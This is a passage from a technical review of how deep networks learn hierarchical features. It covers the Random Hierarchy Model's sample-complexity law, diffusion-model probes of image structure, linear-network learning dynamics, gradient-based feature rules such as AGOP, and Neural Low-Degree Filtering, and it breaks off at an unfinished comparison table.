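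The upper layers can thus finish learning while the lower ones stay fixed. This does not show how good the lower layers had to be before the upper ones could start. Freezing the lower layers at their random initial weights would test that directly. If the upper layers depend on what the lower ones learn, they should learn less well.

Layers that learn from the bottom up can still depend on the layers above them. In layer-wise learning, each layer trains on the labels without any signal from the layers above. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2020) report in *Why Layer-Wise Learning is Hard to Scale-up and a Possible Solution* that this works for simple networks but that accuracy falls severely for deeper ones such as ResNet. They attribute the drop to requiring shallow layers to separate all the classes, which their features do poorly. In ordinary training, the signal to the shallow layers depends instead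 on how well the layers above can use their features.

Alsallakh and colleagues had given the shallow layers an easier task. They added branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers during training and removed them afterwards. The branch at the first layer had to sort images into only three broad groups, and those at later layers into more. The network's first guess was wrong for 34.3% of images, down from 42.6%. They attribute the entire gain to the class hierarchy, but the branches also gave the early layers a stronger and more direct training signal, which could have helped even with labels that ignored the hierarchy. Training a network whose branches sort the classes into random groups of the same sizes would separate the two effects.

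The clearest evidence that early learning has lasting effects comes from experiments that impair it. Wolfe's *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* summarises work in which networks were trained only on blurred images at first. They remained worse than normally trained networks, however long they later trained on sharp images. Refinetti and colleagues cite similar work from 2019, in which early deficits in low-level statistics did the most lasting harm.

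This result rules out the idea that the early phase is just a warm-up. It does not show which layers are damaged, because blurring affects all of them. The early layers may have settled on filters suited to blurred images, or the upper layers may have learned to rely on coarse shapes and colours. Researchers could distinguish these cases by replacing the impaired network's early layers with those of a normally trained one and retraining the rest. If the damage is in the early filters, accuracy should recover.

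## Theory from hierarchical data: how many examples a hierarchy requires

Experiments on training can show when a network's features appear, but not why the network needs several layers of features or how many labelled images it needs to learn them. Theorists have studied both questions with artificial data that they designed themselves, so they know its hierarchy exactly.

### Why depth can help

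A learner that uses only the fact that similar images usually have similar labels needs a training image close to each new image it labels. In $d$ dimensions, the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only as $P^{-1/d}$, where $P$ is the number of examples, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, cite an estimate that ImageNet has an effective dimension of about 50, which means that halving the distance would take about $10^{15}$ times as many images. Networks learn from far fewer images, so the task must have some structure that they exploit.

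One candidate is compositional structure. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, studied functions that combine their inputs a few at a time, such as

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4) = g\big(a(x_1,x_2),\ b(x_3,x_4)\big).$$

With eight inputs, the same kind of tree has four two-input functions at the bottom, two above them and one at the top. A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-n/r}$ units to approximate an arbitrary function of $n$ inputs to within an error $\varepsilon$, where $r$ measures how smooth the function is. If the function is built as such a tree, a deep network of the same shape needs on the order of $(n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/r}$ units, because it approximates each of the $n-1$ two-input functions separately. With $n = 8$, $r = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shallow network needs 10,000 units and the deep one needs 70, ignoring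 constant factors.

The saving comes from the small number of inputs to each function, so a network does not need to reuse the same filter at every position to benefit. The figure for shallow networks is the best possible for arbitrary functions, but a shallow network might do better on compositional ones. Poggio and colleagues consider this unlikely and cite specific functions that shallow networks cannot represent efficiently.

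These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent can find them. Suppose the label indicates whether a random string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A deep network can compute this with little computation by applying exclusive-or to neighbouring pairs, then to pairs of results, and so on. But the label is uncorrelated with any part of the string smaller than the whole, so the first layer gets no training signal favouring exclusive-or. Gradient-based methods cannot learn this task efficiently.

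### The Random Hierarchy Model

To find out when networks can learn a hierarchy, Cagnetta and colleagues designed a family of classification tasks called the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates each example from the label down:

1. Choose one of $n_c$ classes.
2. Replace the class with a group of $s$ high-level features from a vocabulary of $v$ symbols. Each class has $m$ such groups, and the model picks one at random.
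3. Replace each of those features in the same way with a group of $s$ lower-level features, and continue until there have been $L$ rounds of replacement.

The replacement rules are random but stay fixed for the whole task. The $m$ groups that can stand for the same feature are called its synonyms. For example, a dog in a picture might consist of a head and a body, and the head might appear as an eye beside an ear or an eye beside a muzzle. No two features share a group, so each group identifies the feature above it. The network receives only the class and the bottom row of $d = s^L$ symbols, and must learn everything in between.

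Suppose there are 8 classes and 8 possible symbols at each level, with $m = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$. The bottom row is then 8 symbols long. Generating it takes one choice at the top, two at the next level and four at the last, for a total of seven choices with 8 options each. Each class therefore has $8^7$ possible inputs, and all classes together have $8^8 = 16{,}777{,}216$.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with $L+1$ layers on such tasks. They defined the sample complexity $P^*$ as the number of training examples at which the error on new examples falls below a tenth of the error from guessing. Across many settings they found

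$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L .$$

In the example this is $8 \times 8^3 = 4{,}096$. The table shows what happens when only the number of levels changes.

| Levels | Symbols in the input | Possible inputs | Examples needed, $n_c m^L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | about 281 trillion | 32,768 |

Each additional level squares the number of possible inputs but multiplies the number of examples needed by only 8. The number of examples therefore grows exponentially with the number of levels, but only as a power of the input length, because the input length also grows exponentially with the number of levels. Deep networks without convolutions gave similar results.

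Networks with a single hidden layer do not escape the curse of dimensionality. In tests with two-level hierarchies, the number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs. Deep networks also failed to escape it when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them in the "lazy" regime, in which the internal features barely change from initialisation. This happened even when the architecture matched the hierarchy's tree, so depth helps only if training changes the features.

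*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that lazy, infinitely wide convolutional networks can overcome the curse of dimensionality when the target function is local, such as a score that adds up separate evidence from small patches. The Random Hierarchy Model is harder because the meaning of one patch depends on patches far away.

### Where the number comes from

To solve the task, a network could learn which groups are synonyms and replace each group with one symbol, which would shorten the input by a factor of $s$. Repeating this $L$ times would give the class. Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether trained networks do something similar by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much layer $k$ reacts:

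$$S_k = \frac{\big\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(\tilde x)\rVert^2\big\rangle}{\big\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(y)\rVert^2\big\rangle},$$

where $f_k$ is the layer's activations, $\tilde x$ is the input $x$ with synonyms swapped, $y$ is an unrelated input, and the angle brackets denote averages. A value near 1 means that the layer reacts to the swap as strongly as to a different input, and 0 means that it does not react at all.

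In the second layer, the value fell towards zero at about $n_c m^L$ training examples, which is also where the network began to classify new inputs correctly. In the three-level example, the second layer ignored swaps at the lowest level, the third also ignored swaps one level up, and so on. The trained network therefore contained the compositional hierarchy that generated the data.

All levels became learnable at the same number of examples. The lowest level is the hardest because it is furthest from the label. Once the network has learned it, the remaining task has $L-1$ levels, and the training set is already large enough for that task. This result is about the number of examples, so it is consistent with the finding that early layers settle first during a training run.

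The second test explains why the threshold is $n_c m^L$. In the example, 512 sequences of choices lead from a class to a given pair of neighbouring positions. They are spread over 64 possible pairs, an average of 8 per pair. Because the rules are random, the number varies from pair to pair by about $\sqrt 8$, or 35% of the average. Synonyms share a parent, so they have exactly the same number. How often a pair occurs in each class therefore indicates which hidden feature it stands for.

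A network has to estimate these frequencies from its training set. Each combination of class and pair occurs on average $P/512$ times at a given position, and the relative sampling error is one over the square root of that. With 512 examples the error is 100%, which hides the 35% differences. With 4,096 it is 35%, and with 51,200 it is 10%. In general, the differences match the noise when

$$\Big(\frac{m^L}{mv}\Big)^{-1/2} = \Big(\frac{P}{n_c\,mv}\Big)^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = n_c\, m^L .$$

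This is an estimate for large $m$, but it agrees with the experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues also analysed a small network that takes only one group of symbols as input. Its first gradient step changes the weights for each group by an amount that depends only on these frequencies, so synonyms end up with nearly the same weights once the training set is large enough.

The researchers then removed the correlations by arranging the rules so that every group was equally common in every class. The data were still hierarchical and the network still had the right architecture, but its accuracy stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. A compositional hierarchy is therefore not enough, because the small features must also carry some information about the label on their own.

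The number of examples also depends on what the network has to predict. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) explain in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* that each unresolved rule between a group of features and the prediction target multiplies the number of examples needed by $m$. Predicting hidden symbols in the bottom row takes about $v\,m^{L+1}$ examples. If the network predicts its own features for another part of the input, the number of unresolved rules stays the same at every level, and about $v\,m^3$ examples are enough for any depth. For five levels with $s = 3$ and 8 for the other quantities, training on labels takes about 262,000 examples, predicting symbols about 2.1 million, and predicting features about 4,100, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The last two methods learn the features below the class, but learning the classes still requires labels.

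### Gaps and small deformations

In the Random Hierarchy Model every symbol has a fixed position, whereas a dog in a photograph is still a dog if its ear moves by a few pixels. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) added this tolerance by inserting blanks. In their Sparse Random Hierarchy Model, each feature can take any position in a small block that also contains $s_0$ blank cells, and its position does not affect the class. At the next level, each blank becomes a whole patch of blanks. With $s = 2$, $s_0 = 1$ and two levels, an input has 16 cells, only 4 of which contain symbols.

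A convolutional network needed $(s_0+1)^2\, n_c m^L$ examples, up to a constant factor. In a network with separate weights at each position, the factor due to the blanks was $(s_0+1)^L$ instead of $(s_0+1)^2$. With three levels and $s_0 = 2$, these factors are 27 and 9. Reusing filters therefore helps when features can move, although it did not matter for Poggio and colleagues' counts. A weight tied to one position receives a blank in most examples, so the network needs more examples to detect the same correlation. Tomasini and Wyart have no explanation for the square in the convolutional formula.

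They also measured how strongly the second layer reacted when they moved features within their blocks. The network stopped reacting to these shifts and to synonym swaps at the same training-set size. Their explanation is that a feature's shifted versions and synonyms all have the same correlation with the label, so training groups them together.

This could explain an earlier finding on CIFAR-10 that networks less sensitive to smooth deformations of an image also make fewer errors. The model implies that better networks should also be less sensitive to synonym swaps. Tomasini and Wyart could not test this on photographs because nobody had a procedure for swapping synonyms in them.

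### A proof for training layer by layer

Cagnetta and colleagues' law rested on experiments and an approximate calculation. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from about $m^L$ examples, apart from factors that grow more slowly. They train one layer at a time, starting at the input, and identify three conditions under which this works:

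- The label is correlated with the low-level features, so the first layer can learn something before the later layers have learned anything.
- The signal from the label is clean. While fitting it, a lower layer must not pick up errors that later layers cannot undo.
- Fitting the label makes the lower layer produce features that the next layer can use.

In the proof, each layer learns to predict the class from a single group of symbols, and the best prediction is a list of class probabilities. With two classes, for instance, the groups $(a,f)$ and $(c,b)$ might both give $(0.7, 0.3)$ because they are synonyms, while $(a,b)$ gives $(0.4, 0.6)$. The network can use the list $(0.7, 0.3)$ to represent the hidden feature without identifying the feature itself.

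The next layer receives groups of these names, which contain small errors, and first passes them through a fixed set of random cosine and sine functions. These turn nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs and clearly different inputs into almost perpendicular ones. The layer can then treat each combination of names as a separate symbol and repeat the procedure. Ren and colleagues show that the errors stay small enough to repeat it at each level up to the class.

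Each layer needs $1/m$ as many examples as the layer before it. With $m = 8$ and three levels, the ratio is 512 to 64 to 8, so the first layer accounts for 88% of the total. The theorem describes how the requirement grows, not its actual size. Its bound also contains the factor $v^2m^2$, which is 4,096 in the worked example.

The proof simplifies training. The group size $s$ is built into the network, which divides the input into groups that do not overlap. Each layer trains only on the first group at its level, independently of the layers above. Training changes only the linear map after the random functions, so each layer's training is a regression with one solution. The theorem does not cover ordinary backpropagation, which adjusts all layers together. It also does not prove that shallow networks must fail. That claim still rests on experiments and approximate arguments.

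The second condition may be the one that photographs violate. Ma and colleagues found that deep networks are much less accurate when trained layer by layer on real images. This would happen if early layers fitted the labels in ways that later layers could not correct. Other theorists have studied backward feature correction, in which training the later layers improves the earlier ones.

### Learning with labels at every level

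*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves a similar result for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to the output of the block below. Here each image can have many labels. The simplest labels are each the sign of a low-degree polynomial in the pixels, and every other label is the same kind of function of simpler labels. For example, if "wheels" and "windows" are 1 when present and −1 when absent, then "wheels" + "windows" − 1 is positive only when both are present, so its sign could define the label "car".

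The blocks again train one at a time. The first block learns the simplest labels, but its outputs may have the right signs and still be too close to zero for learning the next level. For example, outputs of 0.2 for "wheels" and 0.3 for "windows" have the right signs, but the formula for "car" then gives a wrongly negative value, −0.5. In the proof, further blocks therefore push the outputs towards 1 and −1 before the network learns the next level. The algorithm doesn't need to know which labels belong to which level.

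The theorem covers much deeper hierarchies than the Random Hierarchy Model, whose number of levels grows only as the logarithm of the input length. It can do so because it makes the strong assumption that every training image comes with all its correct labels at every level. Daniely acknowledges that training images usually have only one label and leaves that case to future work. Ren and colleagues' result requires only the class label, but the low-level features must be correlated with it.

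Daniely argues that people provide many such labels when they name wheels, windows and curves as well as cars. ImageNet's categories do not provide them. WordNet adds the labels "dog" and "animal" to a photograph of a terrier, but "animal" is a broader category, not a simpler visual feature. Computing "animal" may even be easier from specific labels such as "terrier" and "spaniel" than from pixels. A class hierarchy therefore cannot replace the hierarchy of simple and complex features that the theorem requires.

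### Are photographs like this?

In photographs, unlike in these models, objects overlap, the same patch of brown can belong to a dog or a sofa, and no fixed tree specifies which pixels form a group. In the worked example, by contrast, every string of 8 symbols is a valid input, and changing one symbol can change the class. Poggio and colleagues also doubt that real problems have to be compositional, since the parts people see in images may only reflect how people describe those images.

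Cagnetta and colleagues compare their law with CIFAR-10. With 10 classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, the law predicts between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is roughly what modern networks need. This is weak support because nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs, and with four levels the law predicts between about 6,000 and 500,000 examples.

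Small patches also contain much more information about the class in photographs than in the model. In the worked example, seeing one pair of symbols typically changes the probability of a class from 12.5% to between 8% and 17%. On ImageNet, Brendel and Bethge's BagNets came close to ResNet-50's accuracy by adding up evidence from patches 33 pixels wide. The theory can explain how a network might learn to combine parts into whole objects, but a network trained on ImageNet can do well without fully learning to do so.

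The best evidence that images have a hierarchical structure comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) calculated the effect of adding noise to an example from the Random Hierarchy Model and then removing it optimally. When the rules allow only a small fraction of all strings, neighbouring symbols help correct errors, so the class survives up to a critical amount of noise and then suddenly becomes unrecoverable. Low-level features change gradually, and some survive even when the class does not.

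The researchers then did this with ImageNet photographs and compared a ConvNeXt's activations before and after. The class scores changed abruptly at about half of the maximum noising time, while the early layers changed smoothly. Beyond that point, the early layers still resembled the original most. In one case a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears. The abrupt change of class is weak evidence by itself, because it also occurs in models where each class is a single cluster. The surviving details are more informative. However, the experiment uses a trained network's layers to stand for the levels of the hierarchy, and that correspondence is part of what it is meant to test.

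*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) tested another prediction of the Random Hierarchy Model. In the model, changing a high-level feature changes a whole block of symbols together, and these blocks should be largest at the noise level where the class changes. The researchers divided each photograph into 7 by 7 patches, described each patch with the vision transformer CLIP, and measured how strongly the changes in different patches were correlated. The correlations peaked near the class change, as predicted. In random images that are smooth but have no hierarchy, the correlated regions kept growing with the noise instead of peaking.

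This rules out smoothness as the explanation, but using CLIP leaves another possibility. CLIP computes each patch's representation partly from the other patches, so when a dog turns into a jaguar, all 49 representations may change together even if the visible changes do not form blocks.

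## Theory of gradient descent: which features are learned, and in what order

The Random Hierarchy Model predicts how many examples a network needs, but not how the network changes from one training step to the next. Other theorists study gradient descent directly to find out which features the network learns first, and whether the lower layers have to finish learning before the upper layers can start.

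### Strong patterns before weak ones

A deep linear network has several layers but no non-linearity. It can compute only what a single layer could, yet it learns differently. Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved its training equations exactly in 2014. They split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns. Each pattern pairs one combination of inputs with one combination of outputs and has a strength $s$.

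In a two-layer network, one weight in each layer carries a given pattern. Call these weights $b$ and $c$. The network has learned the pattern to strength $a = bc$, and training lowers the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - bc)^2$. Gradient descent therefore changes $b$ at the rate $c(s - bc)$ and $c$ at the rate $b(s - bc)$. If both weights start at the same small value, and the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally,

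$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting strength and $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. Growth is slow at first because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, which is still tiny. It then speeds up and levels off as $a$ approaches $s$, so the curve is S-shaped.

A pattern reaches half its strength at $t = \ln(s/a_0 - 1)/(2s)$. With $a_0 = 0.01$, a pattern of strength 4 takes $\ln(399)/8$, or about 0.75 time units, and a pattern of strength 1 takes $\ln(99)/2$, or about 2.30. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached 4% of its strength. In a single layer, patterns follow $da/dt = s - a$, so from a start of zero both would be half learned at the same time, after 0.69 time units.

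Broad distinctions tend to be strong patterns. Suppose a network must list the properties of three animals and three vehicles, and its input only identifies which of the six to describe. Each has five properties shared by its whole group and one of its own. The pattern common to a group then has strength $\sqrt{3 \times 5 + 1} = 4$, and the patterns that separate its members have strength 1. By the calculation above, the network learns what the animals have in common at a time of about 0.75 and learns to tell them apart at about 2.30.

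Alsallakh and colleagues saw this order in AlexNet's mistakes. Part of the cause, as suggested earlier, is that far more photographs bear on a coarse distinction than on a fine one. But in this example a single layer would learn both kinds of pattern at the same pace, so the delay between learning one and the other comes from the network's depth.

The linear theory can't explain how a convolutional network builds a useful compositional hierarchy. In a linear network, every feature in every layer is a weighted sum of pixels, so no unit can respond to an eye only when there is a muzzle below it. Both layers also learn each pattern at the same time, so the theory predicts an order for the patterns but not for the layers.

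The S-shaped curve also depends on the starting weights, as Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, showed with a small linear network whose two layers can start at different sizes. With equal step sizes, the difference $\delta$ between the layers' squared weights never changes during training. Once the weights point in the right direction, the pattern grows as

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4a^2}\,(s-a).$$

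If $\delta$ is 0, this is the equation above. If $\delta$ is large, it is close to $\delta(s-a)$, and strong and weak patterns again become half learned at the same time. In linear networks, rapid feature learning requires a balanced start. But Kunin and colleagues found that a non-linear network can learn features faster from an unbalanced start, if the imbalance makes the earlier layers learn faster. Their experiments suggest that such a start also makes the early layers of convolutional networks easier to interpret and reduces the number of examples needed to learn hierarchical data.

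### What a single training step changes

Even the first step leaves a trace of the labels in every layer. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated it exactly for very wide linear networks. They describe each layer by a table $K$ of the similarities between all pairs of training inputs. Before training, every layer has the same table as the inputs themselves, $K_x$. After one step of size $\eta$ on $n$ examples with labels $y$, layer $\ell$ has

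$$K_\ell = K_x + \frac{\eta^2 d_\ell}{n^2}\,(K_x y)(K_x y)^{\top}, \qquad d_\ell = 1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + \ell^2 .$$

If the labels are 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the entry of $K_x y$ for a photograph measures how much more it resembles the cats than the dogs. The added term makes two photographs more similar if both resemble the same class more, and less similar if they resemble different classes more. The factor $d_\ell$ is 1 in the first layer and 30 in the fourth, so the first step changes deep layers much more than shallow ones. A deep layer's features accumulate the changes from all the updated layers below.

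Bhandarkar and Hanin used these new features in a standard regularised regression and found that the predictions were the old ones multiplied by a constant of at least 1, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the prediction would make the same decisions as before. Regularisation makes predictions too small, so the constant can reduce the error in predicted values. But the new features beat a well-tuned regression on the original inputs only if the data vary especially strongly in one direction and that direction helps predict the label. They proved that one step gives no such advantage when the data vary equally in all directions.

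Strength also determines the order in which some non-linear networks learn features, but as the number of examples increases rather than the training time. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, studied two-layer networks whose target is a sum of separate features, the $i$-th with weight $i^{-\gamma}$. The number of examples required to detect the $i$-th feature is proportional to $i^{2\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 1$, detecting the tenth feature takes 100 times as many examples as detecting the first. "Hierarchical" in the title refers only to this ranking by strength, since no feature is built from another.

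### Predicting a layer's weights from gradients

The theories above use simple networks and artificial targets. Another approach looks for a rule that the weights of any trained network obey. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the Neural Feature Ansatz, an educated guess that a layer's weights emphasise the inputs to which the network's output is most sensitive. Let $W$ be a layer's weight matrix, and let $u_i$ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the values that enter the layer on example $i$. The ansatz is

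$$W^{\top}W \ \propto\ \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i u_i^{\top}\Big)^{\alpha},$$

with some power $\alpha > 0$. The matrix on the left records which combinations of inputs the layer amplifies. The one on the right is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Its ingredients are the same derivatives that produce gradient heatmaps, but averaged over the training set.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023), Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues adapted the ansatz to convolutional layers. A filter sees only one patch at a time, so they take the gradient with respect to each patch and average over positions as well as images. Suppose patches have two pixels and the output depends on how much brighter the right pixel is than the left. The gradient is then $(-1, 1)$, and its outer product is

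$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix amplifies differences between the pixels and cancels uniform brightness, so the ansatz predicts a small edge detector.

Beaglehole and colleagues also used the rule to learn features without backpropagation through a deep network. Their procedure fits a predictor based on similarities between images, computes the patch version of AGOP for it, uses the result to reweight the patches, and fits the predictor again. It learned edge detectors much like those in the first layer of a trained convolutional network. The AGOP rule is therefore enough to produce edge detectors, but gradient descent may produce them for a different reason.

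Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the guess with a relation that they could prove. Their starting point is that the gradient of the loss is zero when training has converged. They assume that the loss includes weight decay, a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ on large weights. Setting the gradient with respect to $W$ to zero and multiplying by $W^{\top}$ gives

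$$W^{\top}W = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_i q_i h_i^{\top},$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input on example $i$ and $q_i$ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to $h_i$. The formula combines the gradient of the loss with the input itself, whereas AGOP multiplies the gradient of the output by itself. It also has no power to choose. In deep linear networks, the right power for the ansatz depends on the number of layers.

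In ordinary cases, the theorem's formula and AGOP lead to similar features. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used each in the same kind of iterative fitting on 120 tabular datasets. Average accuracy was 85.2% with the theorem's formula, 85.1% with AGOP and 83.7% without feature learning. For one family of predictors, they showed that both formulas sum the same terms but weight them by different measures of similarity.

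To pull the rules apart, they built a task with four inputs and the target

$$y = 0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 .$$

Nearly every example has $x = (1,1,0,0)$, and about one in 100,000 has random values. On the common example, the output is slightly sensitive to $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not to $x_3$ or $x_4$, so AGOP puts most of its weight on $x_1$ and $x_2$. However, the network needs large weights for $x_3x_4$, whose coefficient is 50 times larger, and weight decay keeps the other weights small. After training, the theorem's formula had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the actual weights, where 1 is a perfect match, while AGOP's was below 0.068.

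AGOP therefore fails when the inputs that need large weights rarely affect the output in the training data. A rare class could cause a mild version of this problem in photographs, but the example is deliberately extreme. A more basic limitation is that the theorem describes the features a network ends up with, not how or in what order it learns them. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, its formula matched the weights poorly for most of training, and then the match sharply improved until it was nearly perfect.

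### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Both rules need a fitted predictor before they can identify its features. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, predict features directly from the images and labels. Their method, Neural LoFi, builds one layer at a time:

1. Take the current features $z(x)$ of every training example. At the start these are the pixels.
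2. Compute the label-weighted matrix
$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, z(x_i)\, z(x_i)^{\top},$$
where the labels $y_i$ average zero.
3. Find the directions $v$ in which this matrix has its largest eigenvalues in absolute value. These are the directions in which the squared response $(v \cdot z)^2$ is most strongly related to the label. The basic version also keeps the direction most correlated with the label without squaring.
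4. Project the features onto these directions and discard the rest.
5. Mix the remaining values at random and apply a non-linearity such as the ReLU. The results are the features for the next round.

After the last round, an ordinary linear classifier predicts the label.

A two-pixel example shows how this can find an edge. Suppose class 1 contains the patches $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, class −1 contains $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and all four are equally common. Neither pixel is informative alone, since each is equally often 1 and −1 in both classes. But the label-weighted matrix is

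$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with leading directions $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. One responds only to edges and the other only to uniform patches. In the next layer, a weighted sum of the non-linear features can separate the classes.

The matrix $C$ comes from an approximation to gradient descent. Dandi and colleagues assume that the starting weights are tiny, and much smaller in each layer than in the one below, and that the layers train one after another from the input upward. The update to a neuron's weights $w$ then consists mainly of a fixed term in the direction of the simple correlation with the label and a term proportional to $Cw$. Repeated multiplication by $C$ makes directions with large eigenvalues grow fastest, so the network again learns strong patterns first.

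The proof covers only an initial period in which the weights remain about as small as they started. It also requires a smooth non-linearity, but the experiments with images use the ReLU, which is not smooth. Dandi and colleagues present the rest of their explanation as a hypothesis.

### When a feature emerges

A direction can appear to be related to the label by chance, especially when there are many directions to choose from. In Neural LoFi, a feature emerges when its true correlation $\rho$ with the label exceeds this sampling noise. The number of examples required is roughly

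$$n \sim \Big(\frac{r}{\rho}\Big)^2 D,$$

where $r$ is the typical scale of the noisy directions and $D$ is their effective number. For example, if $r = 1$ and $D = 100$, a feature with a correlation of 0.1 needs about 10,000 examples, and one with a correlation of 0.05 needs about 40,000.

Dandi and colleagues work this out for an artificial task with two hidden levels. The input is a list of $d$ random numbers. The lower level contains about $\sqrt d$ features, each a quadratic function of the input, and the upper level is a quadratic function of those features. The label is therefore at least a fourth-degree function of the input, and a method with fixed features needs about $d^4$ examples to do better than guessing.

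Neural LoFi first searches roughly $d^2$ products of two inputs for the lower-level features. The signal is spread over $\sqrt d$ features, so each has a squared correlation of about $1/\sqrt d$, and the rule gives $d^2 \times \sqrt d = d^{2.5}$ examples. For $d = 100$, that is about 100,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors. These features reduce the 100 inputs to 10 numbers, and finding the quadratic function of those numbers is comparatively easy. In simulations with $d$ between 80 and 140, the error fell at about the predicted number of examples.

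Depth helps here because the lower-level features can be detected from simple statistics of the input. Neural LoFi would find no features in a hierarchy without such a signal, such as the Random Hierarchy Model with its correlations removed.

The same analysis shows that learning features through AGOP has a weakness, because a predictor that has not yet learned anything has uninformative gradients. On a simpler quadratic task, Dandi and colleagues proved that AGOP from a standard similarity-based predictor misses the relevant directions when the number of examples is well below $d^2$. Neural LoFi needs only somewhat more than $d \log d$ examples. Dandi and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that repeated AGOP updates need about $d^4$ examples on the two-level task.

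### Edge detectors from CIFAR-10

For convolutional networks, Dandi and colleagues average the label-weighted matrix over positions as well as images. They applied the method to CIFAR-10, merging its ten classes into animals and vehicles. With 50,000 images, four convolutional layers and 4,096 channels per layer, the leading first-layer filter responded to colour, and the filters after it to local contrast and edges. The sixth feature, which they followed through the layers, responded to edges or contrast in general near the input, but only to more structured patterns in deeper layers.

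Edge filters alone are weak evidence for a theory based on labels, because Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained similar filters from natural images in 1996 without labels. Running Neural LoFi with shuffled labels would show how much the real labels contribute. The task is also the coarsest distinction in CIFAR-10, so the results do not show whether the method can find features for finer distinctions, such as between cats and dogs.

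Dandi and colleagues compared the accuracy of Neural LoFi with that of gradient descent on training sets of 100 to 50,000 images. Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent when there were few images, and also early in training when there were many. With more images and more steps, gradient descent overtook it. We would expect this if Neural LoFi captures the start of feature learning but not the later refinement.

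They also tested the emergence rule. In a fully connected network, they calculated six leading directions from subsets of the images and compared them with the same directions calculated from all 60,000. Each direction approached its final form at roughly the predicted number of images. In the convolutional test, which used eight directions and a reference set of 30,000 images, the overlaps also rose sharply near the predictions. But the researchers sorted both the measured overlaps and the predicted thresholds by size, so this test supports the approximate number of images needed and cannot confirm which direction emerges first.

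### Do lower layers have to learn first?

In both Neural LoFi and Ren and colleagues' proof for the Random Hierarchy Model, features are built from the bottom up because the assumptions make the layers train in that order. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, instead tries to derive the order for networks whose layers all train together. Grokking is when a network memorises its training examples and only much later handles new ones correctly.

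In Tian's account, the output layer learns first, using the random features below it. As it fits the labels, the gradient it sends back through the network carries information about them. This gradient reaches every hidden layer, but only the lowest receives the real input, while the others still receive random features, which Tian treats as noise. The lowest hidden layer therefore starts to learn, and once its output becomes meaningful, the layer above it can learn too.

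The weak step in this argument is treating random features as noise. The output layer fits the training labels using those features, so they must preserve some information about the images. Hermann and Lampinen decoded shape, texture and colour from untrained convolutional networks. An upper layer could therefore begin learning from crude features before the lower layers have finished learning. Tian also expects higher layers to influence lower ones once their features become meaningful, but leaves that analysis to future work. His main theorems concern two-layer networks, and several apply only to arithmetic tasks such as addition with remainders.

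Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li describe an influence of this kind, which they call backward feature correction. In their theory, lower layers learn approximate features early, and training the upper layers then corrects the errors in them. Suppose the label is $y = x_1 + 0.5g$, where $x_1$ is a simple feature and $g$ is a complex one that only the upper layers can compute. Suppose $g$ also tends to be high when another simple feature, $x_2$, is high, so that the best guess at $g$ from the simple features is $0.4x_2$. A lower layer that has to fit the label by itself learns $x_1 + 0.2x_2$, although the label does not depend directly on $x_2$. Once the upper layers compute $g$, the term $0.2x_2$ only adds error, and gradient descent removes it.

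Layer-by-layer training cannot make this correction, because it freezes the lower layer before the upper ones learn $g$. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that joint training can efficiently learn a class of deep functions for which they knew of no efficient layer-by-layer method. The table compares the settings.

| Account | Network and data | How the layers train |
|---|---|---|
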